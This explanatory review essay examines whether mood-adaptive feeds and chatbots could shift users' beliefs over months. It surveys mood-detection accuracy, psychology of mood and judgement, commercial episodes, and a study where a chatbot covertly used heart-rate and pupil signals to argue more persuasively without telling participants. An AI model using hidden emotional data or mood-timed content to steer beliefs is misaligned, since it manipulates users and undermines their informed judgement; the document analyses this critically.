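# Mood-adaptive content and its power to steer beliefs over months

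## What is mood-adaptive content, and how do systems read a user's mood?

Mood-adaptive content is content that a computer system selects, orders, times or writes according to its estimate of the user's current emotional state. For example, a music app might queue slower songs for someone who seems worn out, or a chatbot might soften its answer when a message sounds upset. Psychologists distinguish moods, which last for hours or days and need not be about anything in particular, from emotions, which are shorter and directed at something, as when someone is angry at a colleague. The systems described below mostly estimate how a person feels at the moment of use, without distinguishing between the two.

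Researchers usually place feelings on two scales. Valence is how pleasant a feeling is, and arousal is how activated the person is. An anxious person and a dejected person both score low on valence, but the anxious one scores high on arousal. Some researchers add a third scale, dominance, for how much in control the person feels.

Many people use the same feed or chatbot several times a day for years. If the system adapts each time to how a person feels, and if people weigh information differently in different moods, small adjustments might add up to belief drift, a gradual change in what the person takes to be true over many interactions that each look harmless. Beliefs differ from attitudes (how favourably someone judges a thing) and from preferences (what someone wants), and studies often measure only one of the three. Showing that mood adaptation caused a change also requires a comparison,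 most naturally with a mood-blind system, which keeps all its other personalisation but does not use the user's emotional state.

### Four forms of adaptation

Suppose someone has lost a job and picks up their phone that evening. A video feed could respond by selecting different items, such as clips about a rigged economy instead of the usual cooking videos. It could also keep the same items but change their order or timing, putting the economy clip first or sending a notification for it at eleven at night, when this user tends to feel low. A chatbot asked about unemployment benefits could change its tone and give the same facts in gentler words. It could also change the substance by agreeing that the boss was to blame, or by leaving out an awkward deadline because the user seems fragile.

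These forms affect belief in different ways. A change of tone leaves every claim intact, so it can affect belief only through trust or attention. Selection and ordering change which claims a person sees, though each item may be accurate. Only a change of substance alters what the system tells the user, and an accuracy check will still miss it if the change is an omission.

### The adaptation loop

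Most mood-adaptive content comes from recommender systems and large language models. A recommender system mainly chooses and ranks items from a large stock of videos, posts or products. *Inverse Theory of Mind Modeling for Content Recommendation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes how such systems learn patterns from histories of clicking, viewing and scrolling, and how newer interfaces must also decide where, when and how prominently to show each item. A large language model, the kind of program behind current chatbots, writes new replies, so it can also change their tone and substance. Many chatbots now have a memory, which consists of notes about the user that persist between conversations and are added to the model's input each time.

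Both can run the same loop. The system picks up a signal, forms an estimate of the user's mood, delivers content, observes the reaction and revises the estimate. Gena (2026), in *Mind Modeling*, gives a compact notation for a general version of it, which covers beliefs and intentions as well as emotions. At time *t* the system holds hypotheses *m_t* about the user's mental state. It turns raw observations *o_t* (words, gaze, hesitation) into evidence *E_t* and updates:

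*m_{t+1} = U(m_t, E_t, s_t)*

Here *U* is the update rule and *s_t* is the system's own internal state. It then chooses an action:

*a_t = π(m_t, s_t, c_t)*

where *c_t* stands for the constraints of the context and *π* is the policy, the system's rule for choosing what to show or say. The action affects what the user does next, and that supplies the observations for the following round. In Gena's example a care robot notices that an elderly person hesitates and does not mention the day's medication. The person may believe the pills are already taken, may have forgotten, or may be avoiding the topic. One behaviour fits several states, so the robot asks.

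Gena offers a framework without data, but its notation shows that the system helps produce the evidence it learns from. If a chatbot judges that a user is sad and asks about the sadness, it will collect more sad sentences than if it asks about dinner.

Quan, Ding and colleagues (2026) built and tested *PAIR* (Perceptual Affective Inference and Regulation), a support companion that adapts both the substance and the tone of its guidance to the user's mood. The user types or speaks about an event. A language model, Claude Opus 4.8, estimates valence, arousal and dominance, as well as how intense the feeling is and how much control the user has over the situation. PAIR uses intensity and control to choose among four kinds of guidance: change the situation, shift attention, reinterpret the event, or calm the reaction itself. It delivers the guidance over about ten turns of conversation, adjusting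 its speaking voice, the screen colour and an animated avatar to match, and the model then estimates the user's state again. Each evening, a second model summarises recurring themes, the user's corrections, past estimation errors and the results of earlier advice in at most 150 words, and this summary informs later estimates.

### Signals: text, voice, behaviour and the body

The oldest automatic method scores a text by how many words it contains from a dictionary of emotional words. Munin, Ong and colleagues (2025) compared five such dictionaries with people's own reports in *Language measures correlate with other measures used to study emotion*. For spoken stories about very good or very bad events, the valence scores correlated with self-report at .51 to .64 (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). For written accounts of rejecting another person, the correlations were only .07 to .20,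 and in video chats between strangers the relation was not consistent. How well words show feeling seems to depend on what people are talking about.

A user's language can also become more positive without a clear change in the mood they report. In *GenAI-DBT* (2026), a pilot trial of a chatbot that teaches mindfulness skills, its users' language became more positive than that of people using a general chatbot, but the two groups' ratings of their own mood did not differ significantly. A system that scored only the text would have recorded an improvement in mood that the ratings did not clearly support.

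Tone of voice seems to add little to what a speaker's words reveal about mood. Koch, Harari and colleagues (2026), in *Brief speech samples reveal emotional states in daily life*, collected 12,285 short phone recordings from 934 young adults in the United States, who described their situation, thoughts and feelings and rated their state at the same time. When models were tested on people whose recordings were not used in training, their predictions correlated with the speakers' own ratings at .37 for contentment, .35 for arousal and .24 for sadness. Nearly all of this accuracy came from what people said. Models using only pitch, rhythm and loudness reached .15 for contentment and .11 for arousal, perhaps partly because phones and rooms distort sound. The prompt also invited more emotional language than ordinary commands to a voice assistant do.

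Phones and watches supply signals that don't depend on words, such as how often someone unlocks the screen, how far they travel, when they seem to sleep, and how fast their heart beats. These signals are easy to collect continuously, but they are the weakest evidence of momentary mood, as the studies of individual change below show.

None of these methods requires the user to name a feeling. When Koch and colleagues hid explicit emotion words such as "happy" and "angry" from the transcripts, the correlation for their best text method fell by only .02 to .04. In the PAIR trial, 14 of 19 participants described times when the companion inferred a feeling or its cause from an account with no explicit emotion words.

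Nor does the system need a label. Suppose that people in low spirits scroll more slowly and linger on certain clips. A recommender trained to predict lingering will learn to serve those clips after slow scrolling, and it will then be adapting to mood although no variable called "mood" exists anywhere in it. This follows from how such systems learn; it is not a measured result. An early case of an emotional signal entering a feed under another name is Facebook's set of emoji reactions. As Fortune (2016) reported at their launch, the company at first counted every reaction as a like, anger included, and postponed the decision about how to weight them. So the absence of a mood field in a company's database does not show that its system is mood-blind. A better test is to change the signs of mood, hold everything else fixed and look at whether the content changes. (Legal definitions of emotion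 recognition draw their own lines, which belong with the question of auditing.)

### How accurate are the estimates?

The PAIR trial is one of the more direct tests, because it compared each of the system's mood estimates with the user's own rating of the same moment. Quan and colleagues recruited 24 adults in the United States, and 19 of them, aged 18 to 33, completed 14 days of use. They logged 1,093 sessions, about four a day each, most under three minutes long. Participants rated themselves on nine-point scales before the conversation and never saw the system's estimates, so the estimates could not influence their ratings.

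| Scale | Correlation with self-rating | Average error (points) | Correct on low versus high | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valence | .68 | 1.20 | 78% | 52% |
| Dominance | .54 | 1.30 | 72% | 50% |
| Arousal | .24 | 1.65 | 62% | 55% |

With a correlation of .68, the valence estimates account for a little under half of the variation in the ratings, while the arousal estimates account for about 6 per cent. A companion paper, *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (Quan, Ding and colleagues, 2026), reports a valence correlation of .669 instead of .681. Both papers analyse the same deployment, so they count as one sample and the agreement between them is not a replication.

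In the comparison conditions, a word dictionary reached .32 for valence on the same descriptions, and Claude Opus 4.8 reached .64 when asked for an estimate without the special step-by-step prompt. Most of PAIR's skill at judging valence therefore came from the underlying general-purpose model. An ordinary chatbot built on such a model has much of the same skill, even if its developer didn't intend it.

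Eight participants described cases in which PAIR recognised the direction of a feeling but misjudged its strength, or arousal. PAIR converted speech to text before making its estimate, which discarded the tone of voice. One participant felt that the companion took her emotions as "way too extreme" and began to soften her wording. Another learned to state feelings outright because the replies were otherwise too flat. Users also adapt to the system, which makes their mood harder to read the next time.

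The average error in valence did not fall reliably over the two weeks, although the memory carried corrections forward. Participants' sense of being understood averaged 5.45 out of 7 and had almost no relation to the size of the error on any scale. It depended instead on the follow-up questions and on the companion acknowledging the emotion before it gave advice. Users' impressions are therefore a poor check on whether a system has read their mood correctly, and a system could in principle earn trust without reading moods well.

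These figures probably overstate how well a feed could read a user's mood. Participants were paid, agreed to describe emotional events, and did so in full sentences several times a day, while someone scrolling through videos provides nothing so explicit.

### Telling people apart and tracking one person

Most accuracy figures in this field have a more basic problem, which is that a program can score well by learning how people differ from each other, without detecting changes in any one person's mood. If one user rates her mood at 7 nearly every day and another rates his at 3, the outputs of a program that always gives 7 for her and 3 for him will correlate very well with their ratings, but they won't show when either of them is having a bad day. Mood adaptation in the strict sense requires detecting those changes.

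Hammelrath, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing personalized and population-based models for predicting momentary negative affect*, tested how well watch and phone data predict negative feelings. For two weeks, 242 outpatients in Berlin with disorders such as depression and anxiety rated their negative feelings on a seven-point scale up to eight times a day, while the devices recorded heart rate, steps and location. Across the 19,792 ratings, guessing the group average every time gave a mean error of .943, and guessing each patient's own average cut it to .600. The best model, which used all the sensor data, reached .596, so nearly all of the improvement came from knowing the patient's own average.

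The difficulty persisted with longer recording in *Digital phenotyping of affect and stress in emerging adults* (Phanord, Ruzic and colleagues, 2026), which followed 24 students for up to a year with one short survey a day. A model given only the participant's identity explained 17 to 50 per cent of the variation, depending on the feeling. Adding sleep, movement and phone use brought no real gain, at 18 to 49 per cent. A model built on behaviour alone did about as badly as guessing the average, or worse, when tested on students it had not been trained on. In *EmoPhone* (2026), a dataset of phone and wearable recordings, user identity was likewise a dominant source of variation in both the sensor data and the mood ratings.

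Passive sensors do seem to carry some information about individual change in some people, though on present evidence it is usually not much. *Individual-Level Modeling of Depressive Symptom Severity Using Smartphone and Wearable Data*, a one-year study, found that sensor data improved on a simple person-specific baseline for about three-quarters of participants, though some of the improvements were small and few participants could be evaluated. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026), a review, describes work by Balliu and colleagues in which personalised models of 183 people over 40 weeks predicted mood up to three weeks ahead and beat a general model. But beating a general model is easier than beating a person-specific baseline, since a personalised model can do it by learning each person's usual level.

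PAIR's correlations pool all sessions from all participants, so they mix the two kinds of knowledge. The system also received a profile of each user and one rated example event. Nobody has reported how much of the .68 correlation would remain for a single person's ups and downs. Judging from the method, probably more would remain than with a step counter, because each estimate was based on an account of what had just happened.

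The distinction also affects how to test mood adaptation fairly. A mood-blind system may well use the fact that a user is generally gloomy to choose content. That is ordinary personalisation and belongs in the baseline. Only the additional gain from detecting that the user is gloomier than usual tonight counts as mood adaptation.

### The same situation, read differently for different users

Random errors in reading mood would do less harm over months than systematic ones, because they would partly cancel out. In *The Personalization Trap*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2025) found errors that are not random. They gave 15 language models a standard test of emotional understanding. A typical question describes Kevin, who has been in his job for a few years and unexpectedly learns that he will be promoted, and asks what he most likely feels. The answer scored as correct is joy. The researchers then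 repeated the test with a profile in the model's memory that described the user as either socially advantaged or disadvantaged. The profile has no bearing on Kevin, and the researchers had removed nine of the 42 questions because human annotators thought the answers might reasonably vary with a person's background.

Scores changed significantly in 11 of the 15 models, nearly always for the worse. Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from 91 per cent correct with no profile to 80 per cent with an advantaged user and 77 per cent with a disadvantaged one. Llama 3.2 90B fell from 85 per cent to 65 and 62 per cent respectively. One model, GPT-OSS 20B, improved. Adding any profile often lowered scores by much more than the gap between the two kinds of user, so the main problem may be that irrelevant facts distract the models, with social bias adding a smaller effect.

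The test concerns fictional people, not the user's own mood, and the models date from 2024 and 2025, so the numbers may not apply to current systems. The mechanism is still relevant to long use, because an error that depends on stored facts about a user can recur whenever the system loads those facts. A theory of gradual drift would need a small error that always points the same way.

### Commercial uses

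The clearest current company statement on adapting to mood is in Google Cloud's *Gemini Live API overview*, the documentation for a service that other firms use to build voice and video agents. In May 2026 it listed a feature named "affective dialog" that "adapts response style and tone to match the user's input expression". The suggested applications included banking requests and AI mentors for learners. The description covers how the agent speaks and does not mention changing what it recommends. Google's consumer app is a weaker example. eWeek's *Google Gemini Live Adds Accents and Characters* reported that an update gave the assistant more natural tone and pacing, and that the company's product director spoke of the nuance in people's voices. However, a more expressive assistant does not necessarily estimate the user's mood.

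Advertisers took an interest earlier. When Facebook introduced emoji reactions in 2016, Jonathan Adams, an executive at the advertising firm Maxus Americas, told Fortune, "I think we should be able to use it for targeting," and gave the example of a Clinton campaign reaching people who could not stand Trump at that moment. Facebook's policy at the time was to treat all reactions alike.

The best-known episode came a year later, on 1 May 2017, when *The Australian* published a story about a 23-page internal Facebook document prepared for a major Australian bank. According to VICE, the document allegedly described how the company could work out when young people felt "worthless". TechSpot's *Facebook denies targeting people based on their emotional state* adds that the document reportedly traced moods across the week, with teenagers "building confidence" in the early days and wanting to "broadcast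 achievements" at the weekend. Facebook replied in *Comments on Research and Ad Targeting* that it gave advertisers no way to target users by how they felt. The company admitted that the research had bypassed its review process, but said that the data was anonymous and aggregated and that nobody had used the analysis to target ads.

The episode is evidence of commercial interest, but not evidence that ads were targeted by mood. Even if the data was only aggregated, as Facebook said, it would be enough for one form of adaptation. An advertiser who knows that teenagers in general feel unsure of themselves on Mondays can schedule a message for Monday without estimating any individual's mood.

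### The chain of claims

The worry that mood-adaptive content could steer beliefs over months depends on four claims all being true. No known study has varied mood adaptation for months and then measured beliefs, so each claim has to be assessed on its own evidence.

1. **Systems can read mood.** They must be able to estimate how a person feels, including departures from that person's usual level. The studies above test this link. It holds fairly well for valence when people describe their day in words, and poorly for arousal and for passive sensors.
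2. **Adapting to mood changes persuasion.** A message that fits the user's present mood must move beliefs more, or in a different direction, than the message a mood-blind system would have delivered.
3. **Systems have reason to do it.** Something in how developers train and reward these systems must favour the use of mood to influence people, whether or not anyone intends it.
4. **The effects last or accumulate.** Small changes in belief must survive until the next interaction and build on one another, instead of fading or cancelling out.

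## How does mood affect what people come to believe?

Matching a message to someone's mood can make it more persuasive only if mood affects how people form beliefs. Psychologists have studied that question since the 1970s, often by putting students into a good or bad mood for part of an hour and then asking them to judge, remember or learn something. These experiments give indirect evidence about the second claim in the chain, that adapting to mood changes persuasion, because the researchers created the mood themselves and no system was responding to it.

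Researchers also have to ask again after a mood has gone, to tell whether it changed a belief or only a passing judgement. Suppose the person who lost a job puts the chance of finding work by summer at 30 per cent on a gloomy Sunday evening, and at 50 per cent again on Monday morning. The Sunday figure was a passing judgement. If the person still says 30 per cent on Monday, in good spirits, the belief itself has changed. Only a lasting change can build up over months, although a passing one may do damage if the person acts on it that evening.

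### Mood and memory

Someone who wonders on a bad day whether her career is going well may remember mostly failures. In *Mood and Memory* (1981), Bower used hypnotic suggestion to make people happy or sad and then asked them to recall word lists, events from a daily diary and episodes from childhood. They recalled a greater share of the experiences that matched their mood during recall. Bower proposed that an emotion works like a unit in a network of memories, and that when it is active, the memories linked to it are easier to recall.

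The theory predicted two effects. Mood-congruent memory means remembering material whose content suits the mood, such as sad words when sad. Mood-dependent memory means remembering any material better when the mood at recall matches the mood at learning. In an early experiment by Bower's group, people learned one word list while happy and another while sad. They recalled 70 per cent of the words when the two moods matched and 46 per cent when they did not. Bower and Mayer (1985), in *Failure to replicate mood-dependent retrieval*, repeated the experiment with 48 easily hypnotised students. They found no such advantage on the simplest measures of recall and described the effect as fleeting and elusive.

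The same experiment did produce mood-congruent learning. Happy students learned pleasant words better and sad students learned unpleasant ones better, although their mood at the later test made no clear difference to which kind they recalled. Mayer, McCormick and colleagues found mood congruence without hypnosis in *Mood-congruent recall and natural mood*, which reports three studies of 614 people in their everyday moods. Participants also don't seem to be merely playing along. In *Are Real Moods Required to Reveal Mood-Congruent and Mood-Dependent Memory?*, students who only pretended to be happy or sad showed a very different pattern of recall from students in real moods.

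The best estimate of the size of the memory bias comes from research on depression, which is a disorder and lasts much longer than a mood. *A meta-analytic review of the relationship between explicit memory bias and depression* (Everaert, Vrijsen and colleagues, 2022) combined 153 studies and found a bias of 0.24 standard deviations (SD), about a quarter of the normal spread between people. In people who had recovered, the bias was 0.13 SD and could have been zero. When researchers put recovered people into a low mood or under stress, it was 0.27 SD. This pattern is consistent with the bias partly switching on with the mood, but the last two figures are uncertain enough that they may not really differ.

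### Feelings as information

According to Bower, sad people judge things gloomily because gloomy memories come to mind. Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore suspected a more direct process, in which people ask themselves how they feel about something and mistake their mood for a reaction to it. They tested this in two experiments published in 1983, which they recount in *Mood as Information* (2003).

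One of the experiments took place in a small, dark, soundproofed room. The experimenters told some students that the room tended to make people tense and depressed, told others that it made people elated, and told a control group nothing. The students then spent about 25 minutes there describing a happy or sad event from their lives in detail, and rated how satisfied they were with life as a whole. Sad students who could blame the room discounted their bad mood, and it had little effect on their ratings. This is hard to explain with a pure memory account, because these students had just spent the session recalling something sad. The explanations made no clear difference to students in happy moods.

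In the other experiment, an interviewer telephoned students on sunny or rainy days and asked how satisfied they were with their lives. They said they were less satisfied on rainy days, unless the interviewer had first asked, "By the way, how's the weather down there?" The samples were small, with 61 students in the room experiment and 84 in the telephone one, according to the original article, *Mood, misattribution, and judgments of well-being*.

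The weather result has not held up. In *Rain & Happiness*, Simonsohn (2015) reviewed an Australian survey with 90,000 observations and an American one with about a million respondents, and neither showed an effect of weather on life satisfaction. He also noted that the original difference, 1.7 points on a ten-point scale, was larger than the gap of about 1.5 points between people who had recently married and people who had recently lost a spouse. Schwarz objected that the 1983 study was about misattributing a mood, and that the large surveys never measured mood. Simonsohn accepts that the theory may still be right. Weather has a tiny effect on mood, so the surveys are weak evidence about the effects of a strong mood, but they remove the more natural of the two original experiments as support for the theory.

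Other experiments support the theory more firmly. Schwarz and Clore cite several in which a specific emotion stopped influencing a judgement once people had reason to think the feeling was irrelevant to it. Studies of everyday moods add correlational evidence. *Affect and satisfaction time dependency* tracked people's momentary states and found that current feelings and satisfaction rose and fell together, but the design could not show which caused which. *Mood-congruent judgment is a general effect* is closer to the subject of belief because it measured how likely people thought various events were. Across samples of 202, 1,065 and 524 people in natural moods, participants judged events more likely when the events matched their mood, even events that had nothing to do with them personally. A cheerful person, for example, rated good weather as more likely.

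Mood does not push every judgement the same way. *The Arithmetic of Emotion*, a review, describes an experiment in which participants sat in either a pleasant or an unpleasant room. Those in the unpleasant room were less satisfied with their lives but more satisfied with their own housing, presumably because it looked good by comparison. A system could not predict from a user's bad mood alone which way a given judgement would move.

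The theory suggests that mood should influence judgement most when people do not know where the mood came from. Schwarz and Clore think anger may sway unrelated judgements most after it has faded into a general irritation with no clear object. Someone who has scrolled through mixed clips for forty minutes may well be unable to say which one put them in a bad mood. None of these studies tested a feed, so this is a prediction from the theory.

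### Mood and careful thinking

Mood may also alter how closely people examine an argument. *Mood and persuasion* describes two experiments with 162 female university students, in which researchers induced a happy or sad mood and presented a message that contradicted the students' views. Sad students changed their attitudes only if the arguments were strong. Happy students were equally persuaded by strong and weak arguments, unless they had been told to pay attention to the content. When sad students had to do a distracting task during the message, strong arguments no longer persuaded them more than weak ones, which suggests that undistracted sad students had thought harder about the message than happy students had.

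Joseph Forgas, a social psychologist, found that people in a good mood were more easily misled, worse at detecting deception and more inclined to see meaning in random material, while a bad mood made people more sceptical. *Happy Believers and Sad Skeptics?* summarises these experiments. In *Affect and Gullibility*, Forgas suggests that a bad mood may act as a warning signal and make people cautious.

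These results complicate the worry about mood-adaptive content. If a feed showed its weakest claims only to sad users, those claims would reach the people most likely to notice their flaws. A low mood might instead make people more open to accurate but one-sided evidence, provided the arguments were good.

The explanation is also less settled than the early results suggest. Some psychologists used to think that moods take up mental capacity and leave less for reasoning. That idea has lost support, and the review *Affective Ingredients* emphasises that a mood's effect depends on the context and on what people take their feelings to be about. Petty and Briñol (2015), in *Emotion and persuasion*, argue that the effect depends on how much someone is already thinking about the matter. When people hardly think, a pleasant feeling can directly make them like whatever they are judging. When they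 think hard, the feeling biases their thoughts, and in between it can affect how much they think. In experiments that Petty and colleagues published in 1993, a good mood made attitudes more favourable whether people thought a little or a lot, but it did so through more favourable thoughts only in those who thought a lot.

Research on false news seems at first to contradict Forgas. Martel, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Reliance on Emotion Promotes Belief in Fake News*, asked 409 people about a wide range of current emotions, then had them judge true and false news posts. People who reported stronger emotions believed more of the false posts, but not more of the true ones. In four further experiments with 3,884 participants in total, people encouraged to rely on emotion believed more false stories than people encouraged to rely on reason or people in a control group.

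Forgas put people into a mood, whereas Martel and colleagues' experiments changed how much people trusted their feelings, whatever those feelings were. Two sad people could end up believing very different things if one checks every claim and the other goes with her gut. *Emotion May Predict Susceptibility to Fake News but Emotion Regulation Does Not Seem to Help* (Bago, Rosenzweig and colleagues, 2022) also weakens the simple view that emotion harms judgement. In its experiments, people were generally worse at telling true headlines from false ones when the headlines stirred strong emotions, although anger went with better discernment. Asking people to suppress their feelings or rethink the headline in calmer terms brought no improvement, so the emotions may not have caused the errors.

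### Anger, sadness and matching messages

Anger and sadness are both unpleasant, but they affect people's expectations differently. In *Beyond Valence in the Perception of Likelihood*, DeSteno, Petty and colleagues (2000) found in four studies that sad people overestimated the chance of sad events in particular, while angry people overestimated the chance of infuriating ones.

In *Discrete Emotions and Persuasion*, DeSteno, Petty and colleagues (2004) made participants sad or angry, then gave them arguments for a tax increase that warned of either saddening or infuriating consequences if the increase did not pass. The arguments worked better when their emotional tone matched the participant's mood. This follows from the earlier finding, since an angry person thinks infuriating consequences are more likely and so finds an argument that relies on them more convincing.

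This route would require more precise mood reading than the others do. A system that detects only that the user feels bad cannot choose between a sad and an angry version of a message. Anger and sadness differ mainly in arousal, which PAIR, the support companion described above, estimated least accurately.

The wider evidence on anger is also mixed. *Meta-Analysis of Anger and Persuasion* combined 55 studies with 6,805 participants and found a weak effect on behaviour and no significant overall effect on attitudes. Anger helped when the arguments were strong and the anger was relevant to the topic. Most of that research tested whether making people angry persuades them, not whether a message is more persuasive when it matches anger they already feel. Still, the results give reason to doubt that emotional force alone can make a weak argument persuasive.

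### Good news and bad news

Tali Sharot and colleagues have studied how people revise their beliefs. In their standard task, a participant reads about an unpleasant event, such as a burglary, and estimates the chance that it will happen to them. They then see how often it happens to similar people, and later they estimate again. An average of 25 per cent is good news for someone who first said 40 per cent and bad news for someone who first said 10. People usually revise their estimates more after good news than after bad news.

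Some psychologists, notably Shah and colleagues, have argued that the asymmetry comes from how the task is set up and scored. In reply, *Optimistic update bias holds firm* reports that the bias survived three checks, including a different way of sorting the trials and a comparison with ideal statistical reasoning. But the bias can be small. In *Optimistic bias in updating beliefs about climate change*, 604 people did a version of the task about the climate, and the difference between good and bad news was 0.16 SD. About 47 per cent gave more weight to good news, and 33 per cent gave more to bad news. People who update unequally also seem not to notice it, according to earlier work cited in *Valence-Dependent Belief Updating*, so users are unlikely to report the problem.

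The bias also varies with people's emotional state. *An Active Inference Model of the Optimism Bias* describes an earlier comparison in which 15 patients with depression took more account of bad news than 14 healthy people did. That comparison cannot show that low mood caused the difference. Garrett, González-Garzón and colleagues (2018), in *Updating Beliefs under Perceived Threat*, tested the effect of emotional state more directly by changing it. They told 19 participants that they would have to give a recorded speech on a surprise topic before a panel of judges, and gave them difficult sums to do. Another 16 expected to write a short essay that nobody would judge. Everyone then did the standard task with 40 unpleasant events, none related to the speech.

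The control group gave more weight to good news than to bad, as people usually do. This preference disappeared in the threatened group because they gave more weight to bad news than the controls did. The two groups did not differ detectably in their response to good news or their memory for the figures. Among 28 firefighters who did the task online between calls, the more anxious ones also gave more weight to bad news. The laboratory study had 35 participants, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

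Anxiety made people less biased in this experiment, at least by the study's own measure. A system that chooses when someone hears bad news could still do harm, because the order and timing of accurate information can then affect what that person comes to believe.

### A formula for mood-weighted updating

A small extension of the standard rule for learning from evidence makes this precise. The odds of a claim are the chance that it is true divided by the chance that it is false, so a 50 per cent belief has odds of 1 and a 75 per cent belief has odds of 3. With the natural logarithm of the odds, each new piece of evidence can simply be added:

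*new log-odds = old log-odds + w(mood) × evidence*

Here *evidence* is the logarithm of how many times more likely the person would be to see this information if the claim were true than if it were false. Evidence for the claim is positive and evidence against it is negative. The weight *w* is how heavily the person counts the evidence. An ideal statistical reasoner would have a weight of 1 in every mood, and someone with a weight of 0.5 would treat the evidence as half as strong as it is. The weight can also depend on whether the news is good or bad.

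Suppose two people are each 50 per cent sure that the local job market is getting worse, which gives log-odds of 0. Over a week, both read the same two accurate reports. One describes factory closures and is three times as likely to appear if the market is getting worse, so its evidence is +1.10. The other describes new hiring and is three times as likely to appear if the market is not getting worse, so its evidence is −1.10. Both people always give good news a weight of 1, but they give bad news a weight of 1 on an anxious day and 0.5 on a calm one. These weights are invented, but they follow the pattern in Garrett and colleagues' experiment.

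| Timing | Closures | Hiring | Final log-odds | Final belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closures on an anxious day, hiring on a calm day | +1.10 | −1.10 | 0 | 50% |
| Closures on a calm day, hiring on an anxious day | +0.55 | −1.10 | −0.55 | 37% |

The two people end up 13 percentage points apart although they read the same reports. An audit that checked only whether each report was accurate would find nothing wrong.

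The formula assumes that a change stays until new evidence arrives. Schwarz and Clore's theory describes something else, in which a mood alters the answer a person gives and leaves the stored belief alone:

*reported log-odds = stored log-odds + b(mood)*

The term *b* is the effect of the current mood, and it returns to zero when the mood does. If *b* is 0.5 on a bad evening, someone whose stored belief is 50 per cent will say 62 per cent that evening and 50 per cent the next day. A researcher who interviews them only that evening cannot distinguish this from a real change of belief.

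Garrett and colleagues' result looks more like a change in *w*. Their participants gave both estimates while expecting the speech, so a general push towards gloomy answers should largely have cancelled out. But the result fits the formula only loosely, because their score was the correlation between the error in someone's first estimate and how far they then moved it. That measures how closely the changes followed the evidence, so a person could score high while moving only a little each time.

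### What remains after the mood has passed

In most of these experiments, researchers measured the outcome within an hour, so the results can't show whether mood has a lasting effect.

| Experiment | Emotional state | Outcome | Time of measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schwarz and Clore, room experiment | Happy or sad, from recalling an event | Life satisfaction | Right after the recall task |
| Bower and Mayer | Happy or sad, under hypnosis | Memory for words | Same session, in a newly induced mood |
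| *Mood and persuasion* | Happy or sad | Attitude to a proposal | Same session |
| Garrett and colleagues | Threat of a speech | Estimates of personal risk | Same session, with the speech still ahead |
| *Mood During Consolidation Retroactively Biases Memory for Past Emotional Events* | Happy or sad, after learning | Memory for emotional material | At least a day later |

Only the last of these left time for the mood to fade before testing memory. Participants saw emotional material, then went through a happy or sad mood induction, and took memory tests at least a day later. Their memory of how the experience had felt had shifted towards the induced mood, and they were better at recognising items that suited that mood. The experiments suggest that mood can affect memory after the feeling has gone, including memories of things that happened before the mood began.

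Changes in memory could in time change beliefs, because people judge how their lives or their country are going partly from what they remember. *Mood-congruent memory revisited* (Faul and LaBar, 2023) connects mood-congruent memory with the way memory biases form in daily life and with the negative memory patterns found in depression. But the step from memory to belief is an inference here. None of the five experiments measured a belief, let the mood pass and then measured the belief again, so there is almost no laboratory evidence that mood has a lasting effect on belief. The climate study did return to its participants after four weeks. Those who had favoured good news reported slightly less environmentally friendly behaviour, and this bias explained about 1 per cent of the differences between people. However, the study tracked behaviour rather than belief and did not vary anyone's mood.

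There is stronger evidence that repetition affects belief. In 1977 Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino found that people rated plausible statements as more likely to be true when the statements were repeated over several weeks, even though repetition adds no evidence. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. In *The Trajectory of Truth*, Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021) analysed ratings from 567 people who judged new and repeated statements immediately, and after a day, a week and a month. Averaged over the four delays, repeated statements scored 4.52 for truth and new ones 4.14. The gap shrank with longer delays but remained after a month.

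This effect doesn't require a particular mood, so a mood-blind feed that keeps showing the same claim can produce it too. Mood adaptation would add to it only by changing which claims are repeated. If a recommender showed the rigged-economy clips again every time the unemployed user had a bad evening, the user would hear that claim far more often than on a mood-blind feed, and some of the added familiarity could remain after each evening's mood passed.

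## Does adapting to a person's mood make a message more persuasive?

Most of the experiments on mood and belief did not use a system that responded to people's moods. A direct test would compare a system that detects a person's state during a conversation and adjusts its arguments with one that argues without that information. *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) has come closest to this design.

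### A chatbot that reads heart rate and pupils

Wei and colleagues recruited 24 people through university channels. Each participant rated 20 statements about subjects such as education and the cost of living on a seven-point scale of agreement, and picked four they had a clear opinion on. They then wore a virtual reality headset and argued aloud about each one for six to eight minutes with a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. The chatbot always took the opposite side and replied in at most two sentences.

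The headset contained sensors for heart rate and pupil size. In two of the four conversations, the chatbot received data on how much both had varied during the person's last turn, with the person's resting values for comparison. It also had instructions to infer the person's state, choose a tone and adapt its reply without mentioning the signals. In the other two, it had neither the data nor those instructions. Participants learned about the sensing only after the second conversation.

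| Outcome | With signals | Without signals |
|---|---|---|
| Average persuasiveness rating before disclosure (1 to 7) | 3.75 | 2.33 |
| Conversations after which the person had moved towards the chatbot's view | 25 of 47 (53%) | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| Conversations after which the person had moved away from it | 6 of 47 | 6 of 46 |
| Average share of replies containing a question | 68% | 92% |

While participants did not know about the sensing, they rated the chatbot 1.42 points more persuasive when it had the signals. Over all four conversations, their own opinions also moved 0.57 points further towards its side when it had them. This shift is a more direct measure of belief, but it is less certain. Its 95 per cent confidence interval, the range of values that fit the data reasonably well, is 0.06 to 1.07 points, so the true effect could be close to zero. Participants also discussed a different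 topic in each conversation, and some topics may have been easier to argue than others.

It is also unclear whether the chatbot's advantage came from reading body signals. Only the chatbot with the signals was instructed to infer a person's state and adapt to it, so the instruction could explain the advantage. Wei and colleagues separated the two in a preliminary test. Four researchers, who did not know which set-up had produced each reply, judged whether the replies adapted to an emotion. They saw adaptation in 251 of 252 judgements when the model had both the signals and the instruction, in 38 when it had only the instruction, and in 7 when it had only the signals. But the test did not measure whether the replies persuaded anyone. A stronger control would keep the instruction and give the chatbot someone else's heartbeat. If the chatbot were just as persuasive, its advantage would not come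 from the listener's own signals.

Nobody checked whether the chatbot inferred emotions correctly, and Wei and colleagues treat the signals as ambiguous context, not as measurements of emotion. In the conversation logs, the chatbot asked fewer questions when it had the signals, and those conversations were slightly shorter. A simpler possibility is that flat assertions make a chatbot seem more convincing, even if it has misread the person.

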